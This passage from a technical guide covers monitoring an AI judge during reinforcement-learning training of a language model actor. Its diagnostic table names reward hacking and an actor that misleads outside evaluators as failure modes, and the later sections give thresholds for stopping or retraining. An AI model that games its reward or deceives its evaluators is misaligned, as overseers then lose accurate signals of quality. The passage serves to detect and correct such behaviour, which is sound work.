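| Reward rises, but correctness or open-ended quality falls and the judge accepts more wrong answers | Reward hacking | Stop, go back to the last good actor and retrain the judge |
| The judge stays accurate on older responses but gets worse on new ones | The actor has moved beyond what the judge learned | Retrain the judge on new responses |
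| The judge gets worse on older responses too | Training has damaged the judge | Restore an earlier judge and keep it separate from the actor |
| Scores rise on the fixed older responses | Score inflation, as in Meta-Rewarding | Check the judge's training pairs for a preference for high scores |
| Ties increase, but the remaining verdicts stay accurate | The scale is too coarse or the prompts are too easy | Use finer scores, more judgments per response or harder prompts |
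| More verdicts depend on the order of the responses | Growing position bias | Discard inconsistent verdicts and retrain on both orders |
| The outside model prefers the new responses, but people do not | The actor misleads the outside model too | Stop and rely on human comparisons |

### When to stop, retrain or replace

A single bad reading is not enough to stop a run, because ratings can change sharply, as when the actor's rating under the off-the-shelf reasoning judge jumped by 128 points in ten steps of the story-writing experiment. When quality drops, the builder should first sample new responses from both the current actor and the best earlier one, and compare them. The earlier actor's original score is usually too high, because it was the best of many noisy readings. If the current actor is still worse by more than two standard errors, the builder should stop the run and return to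 the earlier actor.

The fewer wrong answers the log contains, the longer it takes to detect a problem with the judge. If a quarter of 2,000 responses (four to each of 500 prompts) are wrong, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers is estimated from 500 cases. At a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 2 points, or up to about 4 if responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. A rise from 30% to 45% would be clear within one round, but a rise to 35% might take several. On open-ended prompts, 200 blind comparisons have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the actor has to win or lose at least about 57% of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

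The builder should retrain the judge when its errors on new responses increase while the actor is still improving or has only just leveled off. The new training data should include the current actor's responses, especially wrong ones that the judge accepted. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a judge with reinforcement learning, then uses it to reward an actor, and reports better results when the judge has trained on that actor's responses. The builder must keep some of the newly labeled responses out of the judge's training to check whether retraining has reduced its errors.

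If the retrained judge is no better on those held-out responses, or the actor exploits it again within a round or two, the judge needs replacing. A benchmark is useful for ruling out weak candidates but should not be used to make the final choice. It is better to start a short training run from the same saved actor with each remaining candidate, including earlier versions of the current judge, and compare the resulting responses blind. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model, because the builder can then start from the actor's own base model and prompts.

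How often to check depends on how fast the actor changes. A loop with a few large DPO rounds can run the full procedure after each one. In online training, a strong actor can peak and decline before the first scheduled check, so reward, correctness and judge errors need measuring every few dozen steps, with human comparisons at longer intervals. For a task with no checkable prompts, only the human comparisons in the log can show when to stop. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the best checkpoint without truth labels, which makes a method that maintains its peak performance more valuable than one that reaches a higher peak only briefly.
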